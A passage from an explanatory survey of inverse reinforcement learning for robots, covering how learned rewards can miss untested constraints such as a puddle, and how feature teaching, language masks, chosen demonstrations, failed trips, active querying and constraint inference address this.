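| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

MMPBoost matched the demonstrator's average speed to three decimal places and mispredicted only slightly more actions than FIRL, but the videos show its car sometimes speeding in the right lane. A car can match the demonstrator's average speed over the whole drive while breaking the rule the demonstrator followed.

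Levine and colleagues say that the constructed features can transfer to any new environment where the components are well defined. A rule about speed and lanes would therefore work on another stretch of highway. But if no component marks water, no combination of components will reliably mark it either. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, the same three researchers later introduced a method that learns a nonlinear function of the features and estimates each one's relevance. This method removes the restriction to weighted sums, but it still needs the right input features.

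A neural network can build features from raw coordinates or from a map, as in the doorway study by Kathuria and colleagues. If the map shows the shelf, the network can in principle learn to compute clearance. But the map also contains many other patterns that fit a few demonstrations.

### Teaching a missing feature directly

A robot can ask a person to teach it a missing feature directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop until a person pushes the arm away. If β is low, meaning that the known features can't explain the push, the robot asks for "feature traces", which are movements from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. For the laptop, the person moves the arm from above it to a comfortable distance away, in several directions and from several heights.

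The program trains a small neural network φ that gives each state a feature value between 0 and 1. For any two states s and s′ in a trace, with s earlier, it maximises

exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))),

so the value tends to fall along the trace. It also pushes all the starting states towards the same value and all the end states towards another. This gets a lot out of a little data. A trace in their experiments had 39 states on average, which makes 741 comparisons, so ten traces provide roughly 7,500.

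The new feature starts with a weight of zero. The robot then returns to the original push and updates its weights:

new θ = old θ − α × (feature totals after the push − feature totals before)

Here θ again holds costs, and α is the step size. Under this formula, if pushing the cup away from the laptop also lifted it higher, a robot without a laptop feature would infer that the person wanted the cup higher. Teaching the robot that feature lets it use the push to adjust the cost of being near the laptop instead.

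In three tests on a real arm, the robot knew two features and had to learn a third. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL using a neural network over 27 raw coordinates and the same two known features. They gave the network carefully chosen demonstrations, which were longer than the traces. The reward built from taught features was closer to the true reward at every amount of data up to ten traces or demonstrations. The network's error didn't fall consistently with more demonstrations, and it depended heavily on which ones the network received. Bobu and colleagues think more data might fix this.

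Twelve people who had never used the method then taught features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each feature. The resulting features were much closer to the experts' features than to random ones. Rewards learned with these features were better than those from maximum-entropy IRL trained on expert demonstrations, although experts still supplied the pushes that set the weights. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach, which someone at home would have to work out alone.

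This approach suits obstacles that people notice. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also applies it offline, where the robot learns the important features before learning how to combine them. But whether learning is online or offline, a trace from a puddle to dry floor only teaches the robot what "wet" means. The weight on wetness stays at zero until the person pushes the robot away from water or demonstrates a choice that involves it.

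Bobu and colleagues also expect people to find abrupt features, such as constraints, cumbersome to teach. A wet-tile feature drops from 1 to 0 at the puddle's edge, but the training method favours values that fall at every step. The robot would probably learn a gradual version, which might still protect its motors.

### Why more features need more varied demonstrations

Including every possible feature to avoid leaving one out creates another problem, because a few demonstrations can't determine many weights. In the shelf example, the probabilities depend only on differences between the routes' total rewards, and three routes have two independent differences, so the trips can determine at most two weights. If the designer lists ten features, at least eight independent combinations of weights can take any value without changing the fit.

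Real rooms have many more routes, so more of the weights are determined in principle. With few trips, however, some features will match the person's behaviour by accident. Suppose an irrelevant feature is present at random on half of all possible trips. The chance that it is present in all four demonstrations or absent from all four is 1 in 8. With twenty such independent features, the chance that this happens for at least one is 93%. The demonstrations will then be perfectly consistent with a preference the person doesn't have.

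More trips help with this problem if the irrelevant feature varies between them, and with forty trips an accidental match is practically impossible. But extra trips don't help if that feature always varies together with the one that matters.

Irrelevant features also caused problems in the experiments. Levine and colleagues attribute the poor performance of MMP and the standard version of MMPBoost in the highway experiment to the number of irrelevant features. Bobu and colleagues found it "surprisingly difficult" to teach a feature from positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data. They trained on one or the other instead, which meant deciding which inputs mattered.

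### Saying which features matter

A person can also make that decision in words. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a human. The state consisted of 19 numbers for positions and orientations. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marked each number as relevant or irrelevant. These marks together are called a mask.

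The program doesn't delete the irrelevant numbers. During training, it adds random noise to each of them in turn and penalises any change in the predicted reward:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × Σ |reward with one irrelevant number changed − original reward|

This penalizes a reward that depends on those numbers, but still allows it if the demonstrations strongly support it. Setting the numbers to zero instead worked poorly with masks from the language model, because one wrong mark removed useful information completely.

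The reward model also takes the instruction as input, and a single model serves many preferences. Hwang and colleagues compared it with a model that took the instruction as input but had no mask. They measured how often each model gave the higher reward to the truly better of two trajectories. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods of this kind and needed up to 4.7 times less data. It generalised well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, but the shared model was trained on 40 preferences, so the total number of demonstrations wasn't small.

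People gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to choose a trajectory from a fixed set, then measured how far that choice fell short of the true best. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks than with no mask, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

The masks themselves were far from perfect:

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
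|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

A language model clarified ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away" by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggesting what the person was staying away from. Its suggestions were right 76.4% of the time. Hwang and colleagues describe clarification as an improvement on every measure, but it missed slightly more of the relevant numbers (last column). That measure matters more for safety, because a missed number may be the position of an obstacle.

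The mask can only select from the state that the designer provides. If the puddle's position isn't among the 19 numbers, no instruction can add it. If it is, "Keep out of the water" would probably mark it as relevant, but the mask alone doesn't determine whether water is good or bad. That has to come from the demonstrations or from what the shared model has learned about similar instructions.

An instruction that doesn't mention an untested constraint can make that constraint harder to learn. If the person says "Go to the dock" without mentioning the puddle, the language model may reasonably mark the puddle as irrelevant. The training penalty then pushes the learned reward to depend less on the puddle.

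### Counting the steps to the goal

Features for clearance and wet tiles describe places the robot should avoid, but the reward also needs a feature for how far the robot still has to travel. The earlier examples computed this distance from a map. A program can instead learn it by counting steps along completed trajectories.

Goal proximity, a method from 2021, counts steps in the demonstrations. As Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, explain, it trains a network f to give the state at step t of a T-step demonstration the value

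δ^(T−t),

where δ is a number slightly below 1. The reward for a step from s to s′ is the increase f(s′) − f(s).

In the earlier grid with a small wall, the shortest way round took eight steps. Suppose the person demonstrates that route and δ is 0.95. The start gets a value of 0.95⁸, or 0.66. Three steps later, the robot is at a corner that is farther from the goal in a straight line than the start was (3.61 instead of 2), but only five steps remain, so the value is 0.77. The reward is positive at every step of the detour, even though nobody wrote a feature for the wall.

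However, the network also learns to assign a value of zero to states that the robot visits but the person didn't. A robot that leaves the demonstrated route therefore loses its accumulated proximity at once, even if it has found a shorter way. This is a problem when the person took a slow route because the joystick was clumsy.

Li and colleagues deal with this in a method called LfCD-GRIP. It repeatedly runs the network with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. If the output varies no more than it does for the least certain demonstrated state, the program trusts the value. When a robot trajectory passes between two trusted states, the program fills in the values between them:

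target after t steps = δ^(ρ_start + (t/T_sub)(ρ_end − ρ_start))

ρ is the estimated number of steps to the goal at each end, and T_sub is the number of steps between them. For example, suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route with 20 steps to go and rejoins it eight steps later with 4 to go. The states in between count down 18, 16, 14 and so on. Each step on the shortcut earns as much progress as two steps on the old route. Early in training the program mostly keeps the old target of zero for these states and phases in the new ones, because without this gradual change the robot failed to learn one of the picking tasks.

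In a small grid world, the robot could move diagonally but the demonstrator couldn't. From a single 32-step demonstration, LfCD-GRIP learned to reach the goal in 25.2 steps on average, close to the optimum of 24. None of the other methods beat the demonstrator. In a continuous maze with 800 demonstrations, LfCD-GRIP took about 100 steps, compared with 113 for ordinary goal proximity and 264 for the demonstrator. It did just as well with 200 demonstrations, though that is still a large number.

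In the maze, a penalty for each step shortened routes much less than LfCD-GRIP did. Routes averaged 112 steps with no penalty, 111 with the best of three penalty sizes, and 101 with LfCD-GRIP. The penalty makes long routes score worse, but the undemonstrated states on short routes still have a value of zero.

The method assumes that the demonstrator took the long way only because the controls didn't allow a shorter route. If the person drove round a puddle on purpose, the method can't distinguish a robot that cuts through the water and rejoins the route from one that has found a better path, so it will assign high values across the puddle. Walls are less of a problem because the robot can't produce a trajectory through one.

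### Counting the steps back to a demonstration

Liu and Zhang's method, MPG (multitask discriminator proximity-guided IRL), also uses a step count to guide a robot that has strayed, but it counts steps to the nearest demonstrated state instead of the goal.

Its proximity function p is 0 at demonstrated states and larger farther away. Liu and Zhang train it to make p as large as possible on the states the robot visits, subject to

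p(s_t) ≤ p(s_{t+1}) + ζ and p = 0 at every demonstrated state,

where ζ is the cost of one step. This is a triangle inequality, because a state can be at most one step farther from the demonstrations than the state that follows it. If the robot has once travelled from a tile to the demonstrated route in nine steps, chaining the inequalities gives p ≤ 9ζ. If it later gets there in five, p ≤ 5ζ. Making p as large as possible then brings it up to the tightest limit, 5ζ, which is the length of the shortest path found so far.

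A tile just across a wall from the demonstrated route may be half a metre away in a straight line. But if the robot needs 12 steps to get round, p can rise to 12ζ. The full reward is

d(s, a) + λ(p(s_t) − p(s_{t+1})),

where d, trained partly on demonstrations of related tasks, scores how much an action looks like the demonstrator's for this task. With Liu and Zhang's settings of ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, each step back towards the demonstrations earns 0.1. Once the robot is on the demonstrated route, p is 0 everywhere along it, so d has to keep the robot moving towards the goal.

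Across nine tasks, MPG's success rate averaged 81.2%, and its margin over the best competing method for each task averaged 24.7 points. It had the highest mean success rate on eight of the tasks, but its lead on locking a door was not convincing. MPG scored 57.6% on that task, with a 95% confidence interval of ±31.8 points, and the runner-up scored 52.0%.

The exception was Maze2D, where ordinary goal proximity reached 96.0% and MPG 94.1%, a difference well within the error. Both had two demonstrations of the target task. MPG also had 200 demonstrations for each of three other goals in the maze, which goal proximity couldn't readily use. Counting steps along two demonstrations was enough because the walls and goal stayed fixed and only the robot's starting position changed. Goal proximity failed on most of the manipulation tasks, where objects and tables moved. Its average over all nine tasks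 was 19.0%.

Extra demonstrations helped more on some tasks than on others. MPG improved on the door-locking task as the number of target demonstrations rose from 5 to 25. It already reached 80% with 5 on pressing a button behind a wall, and its performance on two other tasks levelled off early. With 200 target demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% over five tasks and the standard methods about 70%. Liu and Zhang say MPG no longer has a clear advantage with that many, because the demonstrations cover most of what the robot will encounter. The related tasks and step counts mainly make up for missing coverage.

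The robot can learn the distance around a wall only by moving about in the room that contains it. Four crossings recorded before the wall existed can't provide that distance, and neither can practice in another room. Liu and Zhang's reward also changes with the robot's policy throughout training, and they say it can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch. Someone who moves the robot to a new building would have to repeat the practice there.

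Water doesn't block the robot, so during practice it drives through a puddle and reaches the demonstrated route in fewer steps. This lowers the distance for every tile on the near side of the puddle because of the triangle inequality.

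## More demonstrations, and demonstrations that test the constraint

Once the reward has a feature for water, the obvious next step is to ask the person for more demonstrations. How much they help depends on what each trip reveals, and can be calculated with the maximum-entropy model.

One hypothesis is that the person assigns no penalty to driving through a hazard, and the other is that they assign a penalty of 10. Under both, each step has a penalty of 1 and only two routes lead to the dock. Each trip should multiply the odds of the second hypothesis against the first by the trip's probability under the second divided by its probability under the first. For independent trips, these factors multiply.

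| Room | Chance of the safe route if the hazard costs 0 | If it costs 10 | Odds for a cost of 10 after one safe trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | same | same | 1 to 1 |
| Safe route 4 steps, hazard route 8 | 98.2% | almost 100% | 1.02 to 1 |
| Both routes equally long | 50% | 99.995% | 2 to 1 |
| Hazard route 4 steps, safe route 8 | 1.8% | 99.75% | 55 to 1 |
| Hazard route 4 steps, safe route 20 | 0.00001% | 0.25% | 22,000 to 1 |

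In the room with no hazard, the odds stay at 1 to 1 after any number of trips, for the same reason that the gradient was zero in the dry room. With two equally long routes, each safe trip doubles the odds, so five trips give 32 to 1. A single 8-step detour gives 55 to 1. With the hazard on the longer route, it would take about 221 safe trips to match that detour.

The last row is a weaker test than it looks, because a person with a hazard penalty of 10 takes the 20-step detour only about once in 400 trips. The rest of the time they drive through the hazard, as an indifferent person would, and the program learns almost nothing. A good test needs a detour that a careful person would take and an indifferent person wouldn't. For penalties of 0 and 10, the ideal detour is five extra steps, and taking it gives odds of 148 to 1 that the penalty is 10.

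The 8-step detour also provides very little evidence about whether the penalty is 10 or 20, since the person would almost certainly take it in both cases. Distinguishing those two values requires a detour of about 15 extra steps.

### Watching the same person in several environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) focuses on the ambiguity that arises because the program has seen the person in only one environment. It sets aside changes to the reward's scale and added constants, which never affect behaviour.

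In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. Another cell, y, lies on some of those paths and may also be rewarding. Watching the agent for longer in the same maze can't show whether y is rewarding. In a rearranged maze, however, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. This shows that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with x's.

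If an experimenter could choose any transition dynamics, a small number of environments would be enough to infer the rewards. In the first stage, the agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying where it is and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the probabilities until the agent is indifferent gives the value of its current state. For a room with 100 tiles, finding the best tile takes seven rounds, finding the worst takes seven, and placing every other tile within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes seven more. In general, the number of environments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error.

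Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can build a room that teleports the driver, so they also tested an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 by 10 grid. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Before each round, a greedy algorithm compared ten random mazes and picked the one expected to rule out the most candidate rewards in the worst case, where the agent's behaviour was as uninformative as possible.

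After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27 with the greedy algorithm and 0.97 with the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. Only the larger of these errors is big enough to hide one of the small rewards. With only one maze, the lowest error the researchers could get was above 5. In this comparison the program saw the agent's choice in every cell of every maze, so even unlimited demonstrations in a single maze would not have reduced that error.

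*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also selects informative environments for the demonstrator, to make the learned reward more robust to changes in dynamics. In the robot's room, an experimenter could move a bookcase so that the short route to the dock runs through the puddle in the corner. This would move the room from the second row of the table to the fourth.

Two dry rooms with different furniture layouts could satisfy the rank condition in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they would still give the program no information about wet tiles.

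### Picking a few trips that teach the most

Sometimes changing where the demonstration starts is enough to test the constraint. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with six cells, one grey and the others white. A demonstration that avoids the grey cell shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equal. If the same demonstrator starts in the top right cell, going round the grey cell is the best choice only if grey is bad enough. That one demonstration rules out as many rewards as the demonstrator's complete policy would.

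Their algorithm, SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching), looks for a small set of such trips. Ng and Russell's condition, written in terms of feature expectations, gives an inequality for each demonstrated action a and every alternative b,

w·(μ_a − μ_b) ≥ 0,

where μ_a holds the feature expectations after taking a and then following the best policy. SCOT lists all the inequalities that the complete policy implies and removes the redundant ones. It then generates a trip from each possible start and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most remaining inequalities.

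On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, SCOT chose 17 state-action pairs on average, and the policy learned from them was wrong in 0.7% of states. An earlier method, which selects pairs to shrink the volume of possible weights, stopped after five to eight pairs, and the resulting policy was wrong in 19% to 31% of states.

SCOT needs the true reward to choose demonstrations, so it is mostly useful as a benchmark or for a teacher who can already write the reward down. If that reward has no term for water, SCOT does not select for trips that test the water constraint.

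Brown and Niekum also designed a learner that assumes its teacher picks informative examples. In a sorting task with simulated demonstrations chosen by SCOT, it learned faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL. The assumption lets the program learn from what the teacher leaves out, since a teacher with other preferences would have shown something else. But it could mislead the program about the puddle in the corner. If the person never thought to include the puddle in a demonstration, this learner would lean towards rating wet floor as highly as dry floor, whereas an ordinary learner would remain uncertain.

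### Why a competent driver can be a poor teacher

A good driver heading for the dock has no reason to start beside a puddle. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that doing a task as well as possible isn't always the best way to teach it. They model teaching as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

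In their example, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, even though her own two items are then worth 0.02 less.

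The researchers then simulated a navigation task on a grid with several areas of high reward. The "expert" demonstrator maximised its own reward. The "instructive" one chose the trajectory τ that maximised

w·f(τ) − η‖f_w − f(τ)‖²,

where f_w is the average feature count that the robot's model would predict for the true weights w, and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. In the example they illustrate, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

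Across 500 random rewards, with either three or ten features, maximum-entropy IRL learned significantly better from the instructive demonstrations on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost afterwards. This loss was smallest when the robot assumed a moderately careful demonstrator. A robot that assumes a perfect demonstrator can't distinguish between the many rewards that produce the same best route.

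Both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one was designed around the robot's learning algorithm. There is some evidence that people can give instructive demonstrations too. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes work in which an IRL algorithm estimated rewards better from people who were deliberately showing a task than from people who were just doing it. However, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that with complicated robots, people may find it easier to perform a task near-optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. Most people could probably manage an instruction to start next to the thing the robot should avoid and then go round it.

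Better teaching within one environment can still leave ambiguity that other environments could resolve. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes this limit in cooperative IRL, which considers only a single environment.

### Failed demonstrations

A person can also show the robot what not to do. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, give the program one set of successful trips and one set of failed trips. Their method, IRLF, chooses a policy π that matches the successes' average feature counts, as before, and maximises

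entropy of π + Σ θ_k z_k − (λ/2)‖θ‖², with z_k = μ_k(π) − μ_k(failures).

Here μ_k is the average count of feature k, so z_k measures how much the policy differs from the failures on that feature. The θ_k terms reward such differences, and λ keeps them from growing without limit. The solution has a simple form. The reward becomes (w_success + w_failure)·f. The first set of weights follows the usual gradient, and the second is

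w_failure = (μ(π) − μ(failures)) / λ.

If the policy crosses less water than the failed trips did, the second weight on water is negative. This is true even if all the successful trips were in dry rooms.

Suppose the wet route is two steps shorter than the dry one and each failed trip crosses one wet tile. With the other weights held fixed, the weight on water settles at about −4.7 when λ is 0.2 and about −10 when λ is 0.1. The weight is negative because of the failed trips, but its size depends largely on the λ the designer chooses.

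The formula also applies to every other feature. Because these failed trips were short, the formula would give some reward for longer routes, which the successful trips would have to correct. Shiarlis and his co-authors tested a version of this problem in which both the successful and the failed demonstrations reached the target. IRLF still learned to go to the target, because successful demonstrations take priority on features that both sets share.

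In the scenario closest to an untested constraint, the successful demonstrator's reward covered only reaching the target, and the failures consisted only of hitting a moving obstacle. IRLF was better than ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL at both reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle, and it hit the obstacle less than the successful demonstrator did.

In another scenario, the demonstrator avoided the obstacle, but ordinary IRL still learned a reward that was flat around it. IRLF gave the obstacle and its surroundings a low reward. IRLF kept its advantage over ordinary IRL as the number of starting states for successful demonstrations rose from 5 to 2,000, even with only five starting states for failed ones.

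Shiarlis and colleagues also recorded 47 trips in which an expert steered a telepresence robot towards a person while avoiding someone else. For safety, they produced the 59 failures in a simulator, by deliberately running into people, following them or standing too close. IRLF again matched the good behaviour better, though both methods avoided the bad behaviour about equally well. This is weaker evidence than a test on a robot would give. The researchers had no true reward to compare with, so they fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, and generated the demonstrations for the comparison from these.

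### Letting the robot ask for demonstrations

Risky situations may be rare in ordinary data, so waiting for them is inefficient. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) let the program choose where each demonstration starts. The program calculates the expected information from a demonstration at each possible start.

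If costs of 0 and 10 are equally likely beforehand, learning which is correct takes one bit of information. Among the five rooms in the table, the expected information from one trip is 0.92 bits in the room with the 8-step detour and 0.31 bits in the room with equal routes. It is only 0.009 bits in the room with the hazard on the longer route, about 0.001 bits in the room with the 20-step detour, and zero in the room without a hazard.

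The measure used to choose new demonstrations affects how informative they are. In one test grid, the rewards for mud, water and lava are unknown, and there is a "jail" cell that the agent can't leave. An earlier method requested demonstrations where the person's actions were hardest to predict. All actions in jail are equally good, so the person's choices there stay unpredictable no matter how many demonstrations they give, and the method can keep requesting demonstrations in jail without learning anything.

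Bajgar and his co-authors offer two alternatives, both based on expected information gain (EIG). Reward-EIG is designed to gain information about the reward, and PAC-EIG to gain information about where the robot's current policy might be making serious mistakes. The goal of PAC-EIG is a "probably approximately correct" policy, one whose return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The researchers prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations this takes, and describe it as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators.

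For a robot that will stay in the same room, PAC-EIG has the better target because it doesn't use the person's time on details that wouldn't change the policy. A reward meant for other rooms has to be learned in more detail. If the only detour in the training room is four steps longer, PAC-EIG can stop once the demonstrations show that the penalty for water is clearly more than 4. That isn't enough to decide whether to take a detour that is 12 steps longer in another building. Reward-EIG is the more natural choice for transfer, though it too can only request demonstrations from starting positions in the training room.

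*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) widens the choice to different environments and types of demonstrator. Its method selects the option with the largest worst-case information gain, so that even the least helpful answer is as informative as possible.

### Deciding when there are enough

A robot that can ask for demonstrations also needs to know when to stop. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the decision on how badly the current policy might do. The program draws many rewards from the Bayesian distribution and calculates for each one

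shortfall = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − return of a random policy).

The robot sorts the results and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th, with a margin for sampling error. If that value is below a threshold set by the user, the robot reports that it has enough demonstrations.

In a 5 by 5 grid with four features, this upper limit came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and it was almost always correct. Letting the robot request demonstrations from particular states reduced the number it needed. In a user study, robots reached the performance that users wanted without needing very many demonstrations or perfect ones. In most of the simulations, though, the demonstrations started from random states, so they happened to test many constraints that four crossings from one door would leave untested.

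The test also depends on which room the program uses to calculate the shortfall. Suppose the robot has seen only dry trips and plans with a water penalty of 0, while one in ten sampled rewards sets the penalty at 10. In the dry room, water affects no route, so it adds nothing to the shortfall and the robot can pass the test.

The robot fails the same test in a room with a 4-step route through water and an 8-step detour. It would take the wet route, which has a total penalty of 14 under the sampled rewards that penalise water. The best route has a total penalty of 8, and choosing between the two at random gives an average of 11. The robot's shortfall is therefore (14 − 8)/(11 − 8) = 2, or twice the shortfall from choosing at random. This happens for 10% of the samples, so the 95th percentile is also 2. Running the test on the room where the robot will work is therefore far more informative,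 provided that someone has a map of that room that shows the water.

Simpler stopping rules don't offer this option. Trinh and colleagues' baselines include one that stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations and another that checks whether the policy predicts held-out demonstrations. Four similar dry crossings would satisfy both rules.

### Borrowing demonstrations from related tasks

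Demonstrations of other tasks can provide evidence that demonstrations of the target task lack. Meta-learning methods use many earlier tasks to learn a starting point from which a new task needs only a few demonstrations. For a Bayesian program, that starting point is a prior. If a demonstrator in an earlier task took the 8-step detour, the odds that water carries a penalty of 10 are 55 to 1. Four dry crossings in the new room don't change these odds, so the program keeps what it learned earlier.

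This assumes that the person feels the same about water in both tasks. If there is a 10% chance that the new task has an unrelated water penalty, with 0 and 10 equally likely, the odds drop from 55 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Even unlimited evidence from the earlier task can't raise them above 19 to 1. A mismatch is a concern because demonstrations with a floor-cleaning robot would teach that driving through water is fine.

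As with Liu and Zhang's MPG, demonstrations of related tasks help most when there are few demonstrations of the target task, but they provide no information about water unless a demonstrator had to avoid it.

### Constraints that are dangerous to test or that nobody suspects

Testing a constraint with real demonstrations puts the robot at risk. With a hazard penalty of 10 and a detour that adds 8 steps, the maximum-entropy model predicts that the person will drive the robot into the water about once in 400 trips. Measuring the penalty more exactly is riskier, because the most informative choices are those where the person is nearly indifferent between the two routes. If the detour adds 10 steps, the model predicts that half of all trips will go through the water. That might be acceptable for a puddle, but not for a staircase.

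Shiarlis and his co-authors produced failures in a simulator, which avoids real damage. Brown and Niekum suggest that a teaching algorithm could also penalize dangerous demonstrations, so that it picks safer ones where it can. A careful person can often safely demonstrate a clear detour around a hazard, which is enough to establish that the hazard is bad but not exactly how bad it is.

A constraint that nobody has thought of is harder to test. Bajgar and his co-authors' program can request information about lava because its designers listed lava as a type of cell with an unknown reward. Similarly, a person who moves a bookcase to force a choice about the puddle already suspects that the puddle matters.

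Varying the environment at random can partly make up for not knowing which constraints to test. In Amin and Singh's experiment, randomly chosen mazes removed much of the error without anyone deciding what to test. But those mazes differed only in their walls, so generating more of them would never have produced one with a puddle.

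## Learning the constraint separately from the goal

When a person takes a detour, something has kept them off the shorter route. So far the program has recorded that constraint as a negative weight in the same reward that describes the goal. Constraint inference separates the two: the designer supplies a nominal reward that covers only the task, and the program looks for states or actions that the demonstrators seem to have treated as forbidden.

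The nominal reward is often easy to write. One example, from *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023), is the inverse of the robot's distance to its target. A cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) shows two bridges, with a lion on the lower, quicker one. An agent rewarded only for speed takes the lower bridge, but the expert gives up some reward to take the upper one, which suggests the lower bridge is off limits.

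### Forbidding whatever best explains the detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model, P(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z. Adding a constraint C removes the trajectories that violate it from the sum Z:

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ obeys C, and 0 if it doesn't.

The nominal reward R is fixed, so the program can make the demonstrations more probable only by shrinking Z(C). If the forbidden trajectories had a fraction p of the original probability, then Z(C) = (1 − p)Z and each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. For p = 0.3, that factor is about 1.43 for each demonstration and about 300 for a set of 16 independent demonstrations. But if even one demonstration violates C, the likelihood of the whole set drops to zero.

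With no further restriction, the best constraint would forbid everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only small candidates, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Under the constraints chosen so far, calculate what share of trajectories would violate each candidate at least once.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates.
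3. Pick the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Add it if it improves the fit by more than a threshold, and otherwise stop.

Picking one candidate at a time may miss the best combination, but the first two picks still remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would. For larger sets, the guarantee is always at least 63%.

The threshold applies to the decrease in KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one. A candidate constraint that removes a share p of the remaining probability lowers the divergence by log(1/(1 − p)). Scobee and Sastry set the threshold at 0.1, so a candidate has to remove at least about 9.5% of the remaining probability.

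That figure is the same for four demonstrations as for four thousand, so with only a few demonstrations the program is likely to forbid something harmless. Suppose one trajectory in ten would cross a certain harmless tile. If four drivers don't care about the tile, there is a 66% chance that none of them will cross it, and the program can then forbid it. With 100 drivers, the chance is about 0.003%.

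The program can also turn a mild preference into a ban. In the earlier rug example, the person took the bare route on three trips out of four on average, so there is a 32% chance that four demonstrations all avoid the rug. If they do, and the nominal reward doesn't mention the rug, the program will forbid it completely, because that rules out a route that had half of the probability under the nominal reward.

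Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The program chose forbidden features, actions and states, all of them real constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of the chosen constraints were false.

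### People walking around an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry then tested the method on people. They first ran maximum-entropy IRL on recordings of people walking across an empty space from a fixed start to a fixed goal. This produced a distance-based reward with no information about obstacles, and they kept it as the nominal reward.

The second set of recordings came from 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares, let the program forbid only individual squares, and again set the threshold to 0.1.

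The program found an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly forbade three others. Scobee and Sastry point out that the squares it found were enough to make every part of the obstacle an unlikely place to walk. This also explains why it missed the rest. Once the program had blocked the most attractive squares, the remaining ones were no longer likely enough to be walked on to pass the threshold. With a lower threshold, the program would have found more of the obstacle's squares but might also have wrongly forbidden more squares.

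The missed squares matter little if the robot repeats the same trip. But a robot approaching from the side might take a shortcut across one of them. The experiment had only one start and one goal, so it didn't test this. If the obstacle moved, the learned squares would be in the wrong place.

A constraint on a feature such as "wet" would carry over to another room, but the demonstrations may not distinguish it from a constraint on a single tile. In a room where one of two routes crosses a wet tile, the program can forbid wet floor, that tile, or the dry tile just before it. All three remove the same trajectories, so they make the demonstrations equally likely.

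Still, this evidence from real people is encouraging. IRL learned only distance from walks in an empty space, and a second set of walks provided most of what was missing without requiring the goal to be relearned.

### Neural networks that mark forbidden states

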